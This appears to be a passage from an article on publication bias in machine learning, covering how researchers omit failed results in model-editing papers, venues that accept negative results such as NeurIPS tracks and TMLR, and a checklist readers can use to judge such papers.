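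Reviewers treated null results more harshly in a 2010 experiment by Emerson and colleagues, who sent each reviewer at two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of an invented paper. The methods were identical, but one version reported a difference between treatments and the other reported none. About 97% of reviewers recommended publishing the first version, against 80% for the second, and reviewers found more errors in the second. This finding may not apply to model-editing papers, because machine learning reviewers may behave differently and because the null result was the invented paper's main finding, whereas an editing paper might mention two failures alongside six successes.

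There is also a good argument that such a paper deserves more trust. Suppose a share $h$ of research teams drop every failure from their papers and the rest report everything. Each team tries its method on $n$ models, and the method works on each with probability $p$. If a paper reports no failures, the probability that its researchers dropped some or would have done so is

$$\frac{h}{h + (1-h)\,p^n}$$

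With $h = 0.5$, $p = 0.75$ and $n = 8$, this is 91%. An honest team would see eight successes in a row only 10% of the time, so most papers without failures come from teams that omit them. If the paper names one failure, the probability drops to zero, and readers can accept its successes as reported. The argument is weaker for very reliable methods. With $p = 0.95$, the probability for a paper without failures is 60%, not much more than the initial 50%.

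The argument holds only if teams omit either all of their failures or none. A team could disclose harmless failures and withhold the damaging ones. For example, it could admit that its editing method fails on Mamba, which few of its readers use, but not mention that the method halves Llama's MMLU score. The admission would make the paper look honest without harming the team.

A reader should therefore ask how much a disclosed failure weakens the main claim. In their audit, Gringras and Salahshoor predicted that papers with negative conclusions about AI would test more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no such difference (−0.29 points, 95% interval −0.79 to 0.20). They report this openly, but their main finding doesn't depend on it. They also state in the abstract that the median gap was only 3.52 points among papers with a known date. This disclosure is better evidence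 of their candour, because the gap is about a third of their headline figure.

Reporting a result openly doesn't make it correct, however. K S and Hariharan disclosed that AlphaEdit failed on Phi-3, but their own scores suggest that the test was broken. A failure also doesn't have to weaken a paper if the researchers adjust the claim. A reviewer has less reason to object to "AlphaEdit edits Llama and Qwen2.5 reliably but failed on Gemma-2 with these settings" than to "AlphaEdit works across architectures", because the first claim is narrower.

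### Where researchers can publish negative results

The main track of the machine learning conference NeurIPS (2026) now includes "Negative Results" as one of five contribution types. The reviewing guidelines require researchers to explain the result through careful experiments, proofs or both, so an experiment that didn't turn out as hoped isn't enough by itself. The result must also matter to the field and contradict a common belief, but the paper doesn't have to offer a solution. Authors choose the type when they submit and can't change it later.

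Hase and colleagues' work on causal tracing would fit this description well because it refuted a common assumption with many experiments. AlphaEdit's failure on Gemma-2 probably would not, at least until someone tests the cause. Because results must be surprising, expected failures will remain hard to publish there, and the published record will still be incomplete.

NeurIPS recommends its Evaluations & Datasets Track for papers whose main subject is the evaluation itself, even if the results are negative. A study showing that CounterFact scores don't reflect damage to a model would probably belong there.

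The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is more open to ordinary failures. According to TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They cannot reject a paper because its method isn't new or doesn't beat the best existing one. If the evidence is too weak for a claim, the authors can run more experiments or narrow the claim. A paper that only reruns someone's experiments may still fail the interest test, but a systematic study of how well a method carries over to other models could pass it. TMLR papers can also be presented at conferences, and NeurIPS selected 64 of them for its 2026 Journal Track.

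Researchers can also submit reproductions of published work to the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. It began in 2018 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026, which NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) describes as its first dedicated place at a major machine learning conference. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* (2026) welcomes failed reproductions as well as successful ones. But the work must concern papers published at leading venues since 2025, so a reproduction of ROME alone would not qualify. TMLR must also accept the reproduction paper first. The deadline for acceptance was 30 September 2026, and NeurIPS calls the track an experiment, so researchers may want to check whether it will run again.

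Other options are narrower. The *Call for Reproducibility Papers* from ECIR, an information retrieval conference, does not require a successful reproduction and excludes researchers who repeat their own experiments. Papers must be relevant to information retrieval. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams mention a NeurIPS workshop on the science of deep learning that held a challenge to debunk common beliefs.

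Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* that peer review lets misleading and incorrect studies through, and that conferences need a dedicated place to correct them. None of the contribution types in the 2026 main track is specifically for refutations, although the negative-results type and the reproducibility track partly serve that purpose.

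A single failure on a single model is usually too little for its own paper. Researchers can report it in the appendix of a larger study or, better, in a public compatibility table.

### Questions for a reader

Olteanu and colleagues distinguish between reporting findings clearly and drawing justified conclusions from them. A paper can do one without the other, so the questions below cover both.

| Question | Fault it can detect |
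|---|---|
| Who chose the models, and did they fix the list before seeing results? A registration, if there is one, should match the paper. | Dropped models |
| Does every table include the unedited model? | A broken test, or damage that looks like partial success |
| Did the researchers test general ability after as many edits as they claim the method can handle? | A model that keeps its edits but loses other knowledge |
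| Did every method and model get the same number of configurations? | An advantage that comes from tuning |
| Do the averages for rival methods cover the same models, and does the paper explain any gaps? | A ranking that depends on missing scores |
| Does the code contain every experiment in the paper, and does it use all the data? | Results nobody can check, or an undisclosed subset |
| Does the abstract name the models and the number of edits? | A conclusion broader than the evidence |
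| If the paper reports no effect, could the study have detected a useful one? | A sample too small to support a negative claim |
| If the paper explains a failure, did the researchers test the explanation? | A guess presented as a cause |
| Would any of the disclosed failures weaken the main claim? | Harmless admissions that distract from damaging omissions |
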